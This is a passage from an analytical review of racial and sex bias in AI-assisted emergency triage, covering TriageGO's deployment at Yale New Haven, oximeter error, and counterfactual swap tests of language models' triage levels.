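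That is probably right for the gaps that staff later filled, but the method can't detect a diagnosis that nobody recorded. About 36 percent of visits in each group began with an empty problem list. By the end, the share fell to 20 percent for white patients and 24 percent for Black patients. Black patients more often left without being seen (15.1 versus 12.6 percent) and more often went home from the emergency department, so clinicians had fewer chances to add to their lists. The test may therefore have understated how much information was missing for Black patients.

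The opposite error is possible too, because some conditions on the later list began after triage and no nurse could have known about them. The researchers repeated the analysis without updating the entries for sepsis and sudden kidney failure, the two most likely examples, and the results hardly changed.

A recorded diagnosis of high blood pressure was unexpectedly associated with a lower risk of all three outcomes in the model. The diagnosis was on record at triage in 22.9 percent of Black patients' visits and 15.5 percent of white patients' visits. Perhaps it marks people who see a doctor regularly and come to the emergency department with milder problems. If so, the diagnosis serves as a proxy for access to care in the model, and it could mean different things in different groups.

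The number of misses in both groups is more worrying than the difference between the groups. Using the information available at triage, the model failed to flag about two-thirds of the patients who went on to die or need intensive care. The full tool combines three predictions, so one prediction may flag a patient whom another misses, but these figures are a good reason to keep a nurse in charge.

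### Oximeters that read too high

Some recorded information is wrong. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and dark skin can make it read too high. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients. When the oximeter showed 92 to 96 percent, the true level was below 88 percent about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

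The ESI's danger limit for oxygen saturation in adults is 92 percent. Suppose a Black man with pneumonia has a true saturation of 89 percent, but the oximeter shows 93, so the nurse sees no low reading that would prompt a move up to level 2. A model that uses the same reading, as TriageGO does, starts with the same error, so it isn't an independent check on the nurse.

Training on outcomes can correct a faulty reading only if the model has information that identifies whose readings are faulty. Suppose that, among patients with a reading of 93, 5 percent of white patients and 10 percent of Black patients need critical care, and that a fifth of these patients are Black. A model with no information about race will predict 6 percent for all of them, which is close for white patients but much too low for Black patients.

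In the earlier admissions example, the model could learn physicians' unequal decisions because its inputs distinguished the groups. Here, without such inputs, it can't learn about a real difference in danger. Leaving race out of a model is therefore not always fairer, but including it would let the model learn both the unequal decisions and the difference in danger, so it would be better to fix the oximeters.

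A calibration check by race would reveal the error in this example, because Black patients with a predicted risk of 6 percent would need critical care more often than that. The check is less reliable if the outcome also depends on the same device. Physicians use oxygen readings to decide who goes to intensive care, so a patient whose reading is too high may never be recorded as a critical case.

### TriageGO in three emergency departments

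Testing a tool on past records can't show whether nurses take its good advice and ignore its bad advice. Taylor and colleagues (2025, *NEJM AI*) studied this at the three Yale New Haven emergency departments that adopted TriageGO, comparing visits before and after the change (174,648 in total).

After the tool was introduced, triage identified 83.1 percent of patients who needed critical care, up from 78.8 percent. It did not get better at identifying patients who needed emergency surgery. This is consistent with Teeple's test on past records, in which the model missed about nine in ten patients who had an emergency procedure. However, the older version she tested also counted opening a blocked heart artery in a catheterization laboratory as an emergency procedure.

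Nurses also assigned levels 4 and 5 more often, as the economic study by Levin and colleagues found. The tool evidently did more than make nurses cautious, because caution alone would have moved patients toward the urgent levels. Judging the gain in sensitivity fully would also require knowing how many patients without critical needs received level 1 or 2.

Waiting times also fell. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, an announcement for a promotional webinar, reports a 33 percent reduction in the time to initial care and, for critically ill patients, a 17.3 percent reduction and a median of 58 minutes. Critically ill patients saved about 10 minutes if 58 minutes was the median before the tool, or about 12 if it was the median afterward, which would be a real benefit either way. But the largest relative gains seem to have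 gone to patients who were not critically ill, as one would expect from a tool that sends more people to the fast track.

Taylor and colleagues also found differences between nurses who followed the tool's advice and those who did not, but this comparison can't show that following the advice caused them. Nurses who often agree with the tool may be better at triage even without it, or they may work shifts with more straightforward patients. To separate these explanations, a hospital would have to show the advice to some nurses at random and hide it from others.

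### What else changed when the tool arrived

The main comparison has a similar weakness, because other things changed between the two periods. Levin's economic study compared the 180 days before each department adopted the tool with the 180 days after, so the two periods fall in opposite halves of the year. If a department switched in May, most winter infections would fall in the first period and most summer injuries in the second. The three departments adopted the tool at different times, which helps, but with only three, the seasons and the end of the pandemic may still affect the results.

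The hospitals were also reorganizing. Beth Liebhardt, the head of emergency services, says in the Yale Daily News article *Black, Hispanic and low-income patients deprioritized in YNHH emergency room lines* that they had "optimized our front-end flow and our triage process and physician processes." Changes like these could shorten waits even if the tool did nothing. They less obviously explain the better recognition of critically ill patients, so the accuracy result is somewhat more convincing than the shorter waits.

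A randomized trial would deal with most of these problems, and such trials are feasible. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) randomly assigned 18,000 adults to an AI-supported system, the ESI or the Manchester scale. The odds of dying in the department were 61 percent lower with the AI-supported system than with the Manchester scale (95 percent confidence interval, 53 to 68 percent lower).

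This result is hard to believe. With 6,000 patients in each group, a confidence interval that narrow requires roughly 500 deaths across both groups, or about 4 percent of patients, but deaths inside an emergency department are normally well below 1 percent of visits. Until someone explains the number of deaths, the trial is better evidence that patients can be randomized to AI triage than that AI triage saves lives.

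### Did TriageGO narrow the racial gap?

Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025) analyzed equity in the Yale New Haven deployment in a separate three-page article, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*. *Racial Disparity Report spotlights AI triage inequities*, a blog post by AI CERTs, a company that promotes AI certifications, reports that sensitivity for severe illness rose by 7.7 percentage points among Black patients and by 2.4 points among white patients. It also reports that gaps narrowed where performance had lagged, but gives neither the rates before and after nor any margin of error. The post is a weak source for a clinical result, and the figures below depend on its accuracy.

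A larger gain for one group can narrow a gap or create one, depending on the starting rates. If triage had recognized 74 percent of severely ill Black patients and 82 percent of severely ill white patients, these gains would have reduced the gap from 8 points to 2.7. If both groups had started at 79 percent, the same gains would have created a 5.3-point gap, with the higher rate among Black patients.

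The figures are compatible with Taylor's. If the two studies measured the same thing and all patients were either Black or white, an overall gain of 4.3 points would mean that about 36 percent of the critically ill patients were Black. The true share could be lower if other groups, such as Hispanic patients, also gained more than white patients. According to the webinar announcement, accuracy was greater "especially for marginalized groups," which suggests that Black patients were not the only ones to benefit.

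Chance could still explain much of the difference. Suppose 3 percent of visits involved critical illness, roughly the rate in the Kaiser Permanente data, and a quarter of these patients were Black and 55 percent white. Each period would then include about 650 Black and 1,440 white patients who were critically ill. With sensitivity near 80 percent, the 5.3-point difference between the two gains would have a margin of error of about 5.2 points. It would be just statistically significant, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 10 points. Even with nearly 175,000 visits, the study has only modest power to compare racial groups because so few patients are critically ill.

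The test also probably uses an outcome that the tool was built to predict, so it could miss the same patients physicians had overlooked, as in the earlier admissions example. In-hospital deaths, which are also part of the critical-care outcome, are less affected by this problem.

Three of the seven authors list Beckman Coulter, which sells the tool, as an affiliation, and two of them, Levin and Steinhart, led the data analysis. The article reports no research grant and no additional conflicts of interest. The other four authors work at Yale, and one of them, Taylor, was responsible for obtaining the data. Yale's ethics board controls access to the records, so an outside team can't freely download them to check the result. None of this makes the result wrong, and the Johns Hopkins group has been willing to look for problems, since several of its members, including Levin and Hinson, worked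 on Teeple's study. But a barely significant difference can appear or disappear with reasonable choices about whom to include and what to count as severe illness, so an independent analysis would be very valuable.

Such a tool could plausibly help Black patients more. If nurses had underestimated their symptoms, a recommendation based on vital signs and past outcomes would disagree with the nurse more often, and those disagreements would more often be correct. In ACEP Now (2023), a publication for emergency physicians, the tool's developers call fears that AI will perpetuate bias "justified" but also see a chance to make triage more equitable. They add that such a tool can be adapted to each site's patients, resources and operational objectives, so a result from New Haven may not apply to a hospital that sets its thresholds differently. Adapting triage levels to available resources is also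 in tension with the ESI handbook's objection to scoring patients by the number of free beds.

More accurate triage levels would not guarantee equal waits either. The study that the Yale Daily News described used data from before 2020 and found that Black, Hispanic and low-income patients were passed over in the same hospital system's emergency queues. If staff still called some patients out of turn after TriageGO was introduced, Black patients could receive more accurate levels without correspondingly shorter waits.

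### How rarely studies report results by group

Even with these weaknesses, the Yale New Haven work is unusual in comparing racial groups after a triage model went into use. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI triage, remote triage and related tools. They planned to collect results by age, sex, race, language and socioeconomic status, but on equity they could offer only projections that depended on assumptions, which they say are not observed outcomes.

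They project that, per 10,000 emergency visits, AI-assisted triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients but wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients who could have waited. If the low figures belong together and so do the high ones, there would be three or four more false alarms for each additional critical patient found. Most departments would probably accept that. But the estimate doesn't break down the 12 to 38 patients by group, and a tool could achieve it even if all of them came from one group.

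In children, accuracy does seem to differ between groups. ReachMD, summarizing a review of AI triage in pediatric emergency departments, reports that performance varied for infants, children with complex chronic conditions, mental-health presentations and complaints in languages other than English. Hoffmann's audit also raised questions about nurses' scores in two of these areas.

The evidence is weaker in primary care, where patients often use a triage tool before speaking to anyone. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies with real patients and found only four. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, so none had learned from data. No study compared accuracy between demographic groups, although three had recorded age and sex and one had recorded race and type of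 insurance. A Dutch study of a smartphone app compared users by age and sex, but only on how satisfied they were and whether they followed the advice.

The reviewers are right to call this a gap, but these studies had too few relevant cases for a breakdown by race or age to mean much. In the study that recorded race, the tool's sensitivity was calculated from 16 patients who went to an emergency department, and it missed two of them. In the Dutch study, only 126 of 4,456 respondents had their advice compared with a nurse's, and 14 of those were undertriaged. A Canadian study included ten emergencies.

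Hospitals that already use triage models have far more data, and a study of another kind of hospital software shows what they could report. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* examines a tool that warns hospital staff about high-risk patients. It compares what staff did before and after the tool was introduced, in groups defined by age, sex and neighborhood, and among people experiencing homelessness. Staff recorded vital signs more often in all the groups, but some treatments changed only in certain groups. A health system with KATE in seven emergency departments could make a similar comparison for triage, and within a few years it should have enough critically ill patients for the results by race to be informative.

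## Changing a patient's stated race or sex in tests of language models

An auditor who compares real patients from different groups may need years of visits to find enough who were critically ill. A language model can be tested more quickly with a swap test, in which the auditor gives it the same written case twice with one detail changed, such as the patient's sex. This resembles the experiment in which actors of different races performed the same filmed illness, except that the same model can score both versions because it has no memory of the first. Both versions describe the same illness, which removes the main difficulty of matched comparisons. The test shows only whether the triage level depends on the changed detail.

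### Building a pair and counting flips

The auditor begins with a real visit and writes it up as a short case. *EQUITRIAGE*, released in May 2026, used adult visits to Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The hospital's public records contain no names, so the study added first names typical of each patient's race and sex. It then made a second version of each case, changing only the patient's sex and name. The table shows one pair and a version that hides the patient's identity.

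| | Female version | Male version | Identity hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Keisha, 59-year-old female | DeShawn, 59-year-old male | Line removed |
| Complaint | Abdominal pain, rapid breathing | Same | Same |
| Vital signs | Heart rate 78, blood pressure 211/10, breathing rate 46, oxygen saturation 97%, temperature 98.8°F | Same | Same |
| Pain | 8 out of 10 | Same | Same |
| Medications | None reported | Same | Same |

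The blood pressure is almost certainly a recording error, but both versions contain it, so it can't explain a difference between them.

The auditor has to change every mention of the patient's race or sex, or the case will be inconsistent. Changing the sex is harder in French, where articles and adjectives often reveal it. Guerra-Adames and colleagues therefore had a second language model rewrite the Bordeaux notes. Two reviewers checked 750 rewritten French and US notes and classed none as failures.

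The next step is to run identical text more than once, because a language model can give different answers to the same case even on settings meant to prevent it. In a check of 499 cases for *EQUITRIAGE*, Google's Gemini-3-Flash gave a different triage level when rerun on two (0.4 percent). *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, from October 2026, describes a more thorough check in which each of ten models rated 352 cases five times. Seven models gave the same answers every time. Another, MedGemma-4B-PT, gave the same level in all five runs for fewer than 4 percent of cases, and the researchers dropped it because they could not have separated the effect of race from random variation.

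Finally, the auditor counts the pairs in which the level changed (the flip rate) and the direction of each change. If 12 percent of pairs flip and the female version gets the less urgent level twice as often as the male version, women lose out in 8 percent of pairs and men in 4 percent. The net difference is 4 percentage points. In general, for a flip rate f and a female-to-male ratio r,

net difference = f × (r − 1)/(r + 1).

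If the flips split evenly, neither sex is worse off overall, though individual patients' levels may still depend on something irrelevant.

### Five models and 9,346 pairs

*EQUITRIAGE* ran 9,346 pairs and 22 unpaired cases through five models under four sets of instructions, producing 374,275 usable answers. The table shows the results when the instructions only told the model to act as an experienced triage nurse and assign an ESI level. The two middle columns are calculated from the published flip rates and ratios.

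| Model | Flip rate | Female version less urgent | Male version less urgent | Flip rate with name, age and sex hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to treat flip rates below 5 percent as random variation, and they conclude that all five models are sensitive to sex. The last column, which shows flip rates with name, age and sex removed, casts doubt on this. The two versions of a pair should then be identical, so the remaining flips are probably random. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their answers about as often, or more often, with these details removed, so their flip rates alone are not evidence that they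 reacted to the patient's identity. Gemini's flip rate is clearly evidence of such a reaction, and about half of GPT-4.1-Nano's flips may be too.

The direction of the flips is better evidence, because random changes should favor neither sex. DeepSeek gave the female version the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the male version (95 percent confidence interval, 1.90 to 2.44), and this ratio fell to 1.00 when identity was absent. Gemini's ratio was 1.34. Nemotron gave the male version the less urgent level slightly more often, and the other two models showed no clear direction.

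DeepSeek's net difference is 4.4 percentage points and Gemini's is 1.7. The researchers call their effects substantially larger than those of Guerra-Adames and colleagues, but they compare ratios with a difference in percentage points. Measured in percentage points, Guerra-Adames and colleagues' results are 1.1 in France and 2.2 in the United States. Gemini's difference falls between the two, and DeepSeek's is two to four times as large.

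For chest pain, DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version less urgent in 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was nearly five to one. DeepSeek's ratio across all complaints was highest at ages 45 to 64, so its answer would be most likely to depend on sex for a patient like Ruth, who is 56 and has chest pressure.

The researchers deliberately included many rare cases, so the 12 percent flip rate does not predict the rate in a hospital. Level 1 cases made up 17 percent of their sample but 6 percent of the visits they drew it from. The models were also not good at the task. Gemini, the most accurate, matched the nurse's level in 44 percent of cases, though nurses can see the patient and are sometimes wrong.

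### How a biased model can look well calibrated

DeepSeek had the strongest bias against women in the swap test. This is compatible with the hospital admission rates, which differed by no more than 1.3 percentage points between male and female versions at each triage level it assigned.

Suppose a model is given male versions of 2,000 real patients' cases and puts 1,000 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. The hospital admitted 580 of the patients at level 2 and 430 of those at level 3. For the female versions of the same cases, the model moves 80 patients from level 2 to level 3, and the hospital had admitted 40 of them. The admission rate rises from 58.0 to 58.7 percent (540 of 920) at level 2 and from 43.0 to 43.5 percent (470 of 1,080) at level 3. Both rates change by less than a percentage point, even though the model rates 80 women as less urgent than otherwise identical men.

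The study appears to have calculated calibration by attaching the same real outcome to both versions of each case. If so, a small gap was almost guaranteed, because DeepSeek assigned the same triage level to both versions in 88 percent of pairs. The result is good evidence that a calibration check can miss a directional bias, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek would be well calibrated for real men and women, who differ in more than their stated sex.

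### Race and sex together

The pattern for race is different, and many models give patients from minority groups more urgent levels. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an early version of a much larger project, tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases. Each case had 23 versions that named a social group and one that named none. Across all the models, Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients got an "urgent" rating about 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often than patients with no label. The differences were much larger when the models judged whether the patient needed a mental-health assessment.

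The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to *EQUITRIAGE*, it covered 1.7 million responses to 1,000 cases, half of them real, in 32 variations. According to the October 2026 audit, it found medically unsupported differences by race, housing, income, and sexual and gender identity.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, tested race and sex together. They wrote 12 versions of each case, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and ran them through seven models from 2024 and early 2025. On average, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated white women 0.29 levels more urgent than white men, but rated Black women and Black men the same. A test of sex alone would have shown only the overall gap of 0.11. The largest gap was between Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, whose average level was 2.38, and white men, whose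 average was 3.05.

The Emergency Nurses Association's warning against averaging levels applies here. The sample also seems to have been only about 65 cases, since all 12 of GPT-4o-mini's published averages are multiples of 1/65. Still, the differences were statistically significant, and white men were not the most favored group in any of the models. Lee and colleagues suspect that training intended to make the models behave well went too far, but they didn't test this.

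### Hiding identity and changing the instructions

The obvious remedy is to withhold the patient's race and sex. The two versions of a test case then become identical, so the model treats them equally apart from random variation. Other details in a real record can still hint at the patient's race or sex. The main question is how much accuracy the model loses without this information.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, all five models agreed less with the nurses when the researchers hid name, age and sex. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini fell from 0.60 to 0.58 and Nemotron from 0.44 to 0.21. Hiding age probably caused some of this drop, because age matters for triage. Guerra-Adames and colleagues removed only sex from the US records and retrained their model. The difference between men's and women's average predicted levels shrank from 0.033 to almost zero, and agreement with the nurses rose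 slightly, from 0.60 to 0.63. This evidence suggests that hiding sex does not reduce a triage model's overall accuracy much, though it could reduce accuracy more for particular complaints.

*EQUITRIAGE* also reports that DeepSeek still disadvantaged women, at a ratio of 1.25, when the researchers hid name and sex but kept age. They attribute the remaining bias to age, which is doubtful because both versions of a pair have the same age. The test apparently compared each shortened case with its original, which still stated the patient's sex, so the ratio may reflect the very information the researchers meant to remove.

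*EQUITRIAGE* tested another remedy, instructing the models to use only signs of clinical severity and to disregard age, gender, race and name. Gemini's female-to-male ratio improved from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of accuracy, while DeepSeek's hardly changed. Mistral's flip rate rose from 13 to 34 percent and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 10 to 38 percent. Mentioning sex in the instructions may have made these two models more sensitive to it, or their answers may have become more erratic. Running identical cases twice under the same instructions would have distinguished the two explanations.

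Asking the models to reason step by step made the results worse. Agreement with nurses fell for all five, and flip rates rose to between 47 and 64 percent for all but Gemini. Gemini put 93 percent of patients at level 1, which would make triage pointless. DeepSeek's net difference against women roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 percentage points, because many more pairs flipped. An auditor who looked only at its ratio would have seen an improvement, from 2.15 to 1.35.

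Lee and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning generally reduced differences between groups. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the significant effects of race and sex disappeared. In GPT-4o, however, differences across combinations of race and sex became significant only with step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons by default before answering, showed no significant differences.

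The two studies used different models and measures. Lee and colleagues compared average levels, in which random changes largely cancel out, while a flip rate counts every change. A parsing error may also explain the difference. The *EQUITRIAGE* instructions asked for numbered steps and limited the length of the answer. If some answers were cut off before the final level, a program searching for a number from 1 to 5 could have picked up a step number instead. Gemini's collapse to level 1 makes this worth checking before concluding that reasoning itself makes triage less fair.

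### Teams of models

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, hoping the group will correct individual mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether this also corrects bias. In each team, five copies of one model independently chose a triage level, then revised it twice after seeing some or all of the others' decisions. A final step used their answers to make the team's decision.

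The researchers tested five models in four patterns of communication, which gave 20 configurations. In one pattern, every copy of the model received all the other copies' answers. The other three patterns arranged the copies in a ring, in a chain, or around a central copy. Each configuration scored 120 real Boston cases three times, in versions that differed only by a word such as "Black" or "White."

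The Black versions got more urgent levels on average in all 20 configurations. The gap was small, from 0.019 to 0.069 of a level, or about the same as making 2 to 7 patients in every 100 one level more urgent. But it was very consistent: the Black versions got more urgent levels in 57 of the 60 separate runs, and the other three showed no difference.

One case shows why discussion didn't help. A 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a procedure and a history of sudden cardiac arrest. When the record listed him as White, all five copies of the model chose level 3 and kept that rating after discussion. When it listed him as Black, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, and after one round of discussion the two switched to level 2. Both teams ended up unanimous but one level apart, and either decision would look reasonable to someone who read only that record.

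Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem either. Wang and colleagues had two of the models explain each decision. In the pairs where the team's final level differed, none of the 1,983 explanations mentioned race.

Three attempts to narrow the gap failed. Telling the final step to be fair changed the gap by at most 0.02 of a level, in no consistent direction. Removing race from the text at the final step did no better, because the five recommendations already reflected the patient's race by then. Warning every copy about stereotypes and telling it to set them aside widened the gap in 17 of the 20 configurations.

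The remedy that worked gave each of the five copies a different version of the patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, and one with no race stated. The final step received their five answers and the version without race. Wang and colleagues report that this reduced the disparity by 67 to 94 percent when every copy received all the others' answers. That figure compares disagreement inside the team, measured as the remaining gap between the copy given the Black version and the copy given the White version, with the gap in an ordinary team's final decisions. The new team's final decision can't depend on the patient's stated race, because the team receives the same five versions whatever that race is.

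Withholding race from all five copies also removes the gap by design, and Wang and colleagues found this almost exactly as accurate as using the mixed team. It is also simpler, so a hospital would need a good reason to prefer the mixed team. They suggest that the mixed team could help when a record still contains indirect signs of race, but they did not test this. The mixed team's results also depend on how its copies communicate. When the copies communicated in a chain, the disagreement inside the mixed team was larger than the ordinary team's gap for three of the five models.

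Most of the matched comparisons found that nurses gave Black patients less urgent levels than similar white patients, so the models' bias might seem a useful correction. Wang and colleagues argue against treating it as one, because care should depend on what the patient needs, and moving some people up the queue uses resources that others are waiting for. Their argument is strongest when the record is accurate. If records tend to understate how ill Black patients are, for example because of missing diagnoses, some upward adjustment could be right on average. But a hospital that wanted such an adjustment should choose its size deliberately and check it against patients' outcomes, rather than rely on an accidental effect that varies with the model and the way its copies communicate.

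### Adding details to children's cases

The October 2026 audit covers ten models that hospitals can run on their own computers. The researchers added a line to a child's case, such as the family's language, race or insurance, rather than swapping one word for another, and compared the new triage level with the original. They told the models to ignore such details. A small model they had trained on triage cases changed its level after 5 percent of the additions. Qwen2.5-7B, the same model without that training, did so after 16 percent, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so after 41 percent.

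These rates overstate the effect of belonging to a particular group, because adding almost any line can change a model's answer. The line stating that the family spoke English changed the untrained Qwen model's triage level in 19 percent of cases, to a more urgent level in 5 percent and a less urgent one in 14 percent. Comparing one added line with another is more informative. When the line said instead that the family needed an interpreter, the model chose a more urgent level in 17 percent of cases and a less urgent one in 9 percent. The model therefore tended to rate children who needed an interpreter as more urgent, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that nurses more often undertriaged Spanish-preferring children in a mental-health crisis. In the specially trained model, the difference between the two lines nearly disappeared.

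A model that ignores all new information would pass every one of these tests, so the researchers also added facts that should change the level. When the added line said the child was having a seizure, their trained model chose a more urgent level in every case. When the line described severe breathing trouble with low oxygen, the model did so in 93 percent of cases. The audit did not test the child's sex. The model also learned partly from nurses' scores, so it may have inherited errors that adding a line can't reveal.

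### Using a model to examine nurses' records

Guerra-Adames and colleagues studied nurses' triage decisions by changing the patient's stated sex in records given to a model trained to copy nurses' scores. On average, the model scored the female versions as slightly less urgent than the male versions. The gap was negligible at the most urgent level and largest at level 3, where nurses have the most discretion.

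The difference also appeared mainly in records from female nurses. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learned a real pattern in the records, since a random quirk would be unlikely to vary with the nurse's sex. They don't claim to know the reason. Male nurses handled only about a fifth of these visits, so the results for them are less certain.

Men who come to an emergency department may be sicker than women, but the researchers argue that this can't explain the gap because both versions of a pair contain the same clinical facts. Their argument holds for recorded facts but not for unrecorded signs, which also limit matched comparisons. If more men than women with chest pain are sweating, and nurses act on the sweating without recording it, a model trained on the nurses' scores will learn to use sex as a clue to sweating. Swapping the patient's sex will then change the model's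 score, even though the nurses applied the same rule to everyone.

The researchers calculate that a difference of 1.1 percentage points, applied to all emergency visits in France, would result in about 110,000 additional less urgent scores for women each year. They advise readers to give this number little weight, because it assumes that a small effect in a model carries over unchanged to patient care. They call for clinicians to review the affected cases and for a comparison with waiting times and outcomes.

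### When sex or age should matter

A swap test can show that a model's answer depends on a word, but not whether the dependence is wrong or which version of the patient was given the right triage level. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, illustrates this difficulty. Wong gave three models the same symptoms, two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, and changed only the patient's stated age and sex. Each model answered 30 times for each patient, and the table shows how often it recommended the emergency room.

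| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Age 38, sex not stated | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The gap at age 25 is far larger than any gap in the other studies. Wong attributes it to idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a rise in pressure around the brain with no known cause. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Gemini and Claude named IIH in every answer about a 25-year-old woman, and the models usually recommended a doctor's appointment for her. For men, they more often raised the possibility of a tumor and recommended the emergency room.

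This explanation is plausible, but the diagnosis can't fully explain which patients the models sent to the emergency room. Claude named IIH in 87 percent of its answers about the 38-year-old woman but sent her there every time. Gemini never sent the 25-year-old woman, although it mentioned a possible mass in 87 percent of its answers about her.

The models were right that sex affects the likely diagnosis, but that doesn't necessarily mean it should affect the urgency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tumor or blood clot causes these symptoms in 30 percent of young men and 10 percent of young women. If a department wants a same-day scan whenever the chance is above 2 percent, both patients need one. IIH can also cause permanent loss of sight, so Wong argues that the symptoms need urgent attention whatever the cause. On this view, the models guessed reasonably at the diagnosis but made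 an error in triage.

But Wong did not ask clinicians to score the case, so the study can't establish whether the men's rate or the women's was closer to correct. Many of the answers that recommended an appointment also called for urgent evaluation, which could mean a delay of hours rather than weeks. All 630 answers concern one set of symptoms, so they measure how consistently a model answers the same question, but not how it would treat young women with other complaints.

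Age affects urgency more often than sex does. Chest pain is more worrying at 65 than at 25, and children have their own limits for vital signs, so a model that ignored age would be worse at triage. Sex matters for some complaints, and *EQUITRIAGE* left 22 cases out of its pairs because they involved conditions such as prostate or ovarian problems. It can also matter in less obvious ways. A model that followed the ESI handbook's advice about heart attacks in women might put Ruth at level 2 and an otherwise identical man at level 3. The model would fail the swap test, but this difference would be easier to defend than DeepSeek's tendency to do the opposite.

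Even race can help in judging a patient's risk, because oximeters can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with dark skin. If two men have the same reading and a model gives the Black man a more urgent level, that counts as a flip, even though the more urgent level could be safer for him.

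## Labels and indirect cues in records that change a model's ranking

If a model's triage levels depend on race or sex, a hospital can delete both from the record. But the record may still show what insurance the patient has, whether she has a home, how often she has come to the emergency department and what earlier clinicians thought of her. A model can treat any of these as a sign of how ill she is, and some are also clues to her race or sex.

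*Write It Like You See It* (2022) reports that clinical notes differ in content and language by patients' race, and that these differences lead models to different recommendations. The clues may be faint, since an earlier model it cites could tell a white patient's notes from those of a patient who wasn't white only about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race even from vital signs alone, which every triage model needs. Removing race from a model's inputs can still help. Licoppe and colleagues found that their admission model was less sensitive for Black and Hispanic patients when race was among its inputs.

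A cue can also favor one group without revealing who belongs to it. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) found that white patients at Beth Israel Deaconess were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients at the same triage level, and that a language model treated ambulance arrival as a sign of severity. Suppose 40 percent of white patients and 30 percent of Black patients come by ambulance, and the model moves one in five ambulance patients up a level. It would then move up 8 percent of white patients and 6 percent of Black patients. If nurses also gave Black patients less urgent levels than equally sick white patients, the ambulance gap between equally sick patients would probably be larger than the one Zhang measured.

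### Opposite cues that push the same way

Zhang tested 32 cues, including insurance, employment, past visits, neighborhood crime and time of arrival. Some came from earlier research, and ChatGPT suggested the rest. ChatGPT also drafted a favorable and an unfavorable sentence for each cue, which Zhang edited to remove anything that should affect an ESI level. For insurance, the patient either "has comprehensive private insurance coverage" or "is uninsured and reports delaying care due to cost concerns." GPT-4o-mini scored 220 Boston visits without any added sentence and then with each sentence added separately, for a total of about 14,000 altered cases.

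For three quarters of the cues, the favorable and unfavorable sentences led to significantly different average levels. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 32 tests. But for some cues, both sentences moved the average level in the same direction. Zhang concludes that the model was reacting to the presence of certain words without understanding them.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, the audit of children's cases described earlier, offers another explanation, because almost any added line changed some answers. Its figures help separate the effect of adding a line from the effect of the line's meaning. The table shows how often each line changed the level that Qwen2.5-7B assigned before it had any training on triage.

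| Added line | Less urgent level | More urgent level |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency visits in the past six months | 19.6% | 3.1% |
| Multiple visits for similar complaints | 19.3% | 6.0% |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| No psychiatric history | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis and past hospitalization | 1.7% | 14.2% |

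For each line, let the net shift be the share of cases that became less urgent minus the share that became more urgent. If A is the net shift for the favorable line and B for the unfavorable one, then

effect of adding a line = (A + B)/2

effect of its meaning = A − B.

For past visits, A is 16.5 points and B is 13.4, so adding a line had an effect of about 15 points and the line's meaning had an effect of only 3. For housing, adding a line had an effect of about 2 points and its meaning had an effect of 31. The same model was therefore sensitive to the meaning of the housing line but barely to that of the past-visits line, so two shifts in the same direction for one cue don't show that a model is insensitive to meaning in general.

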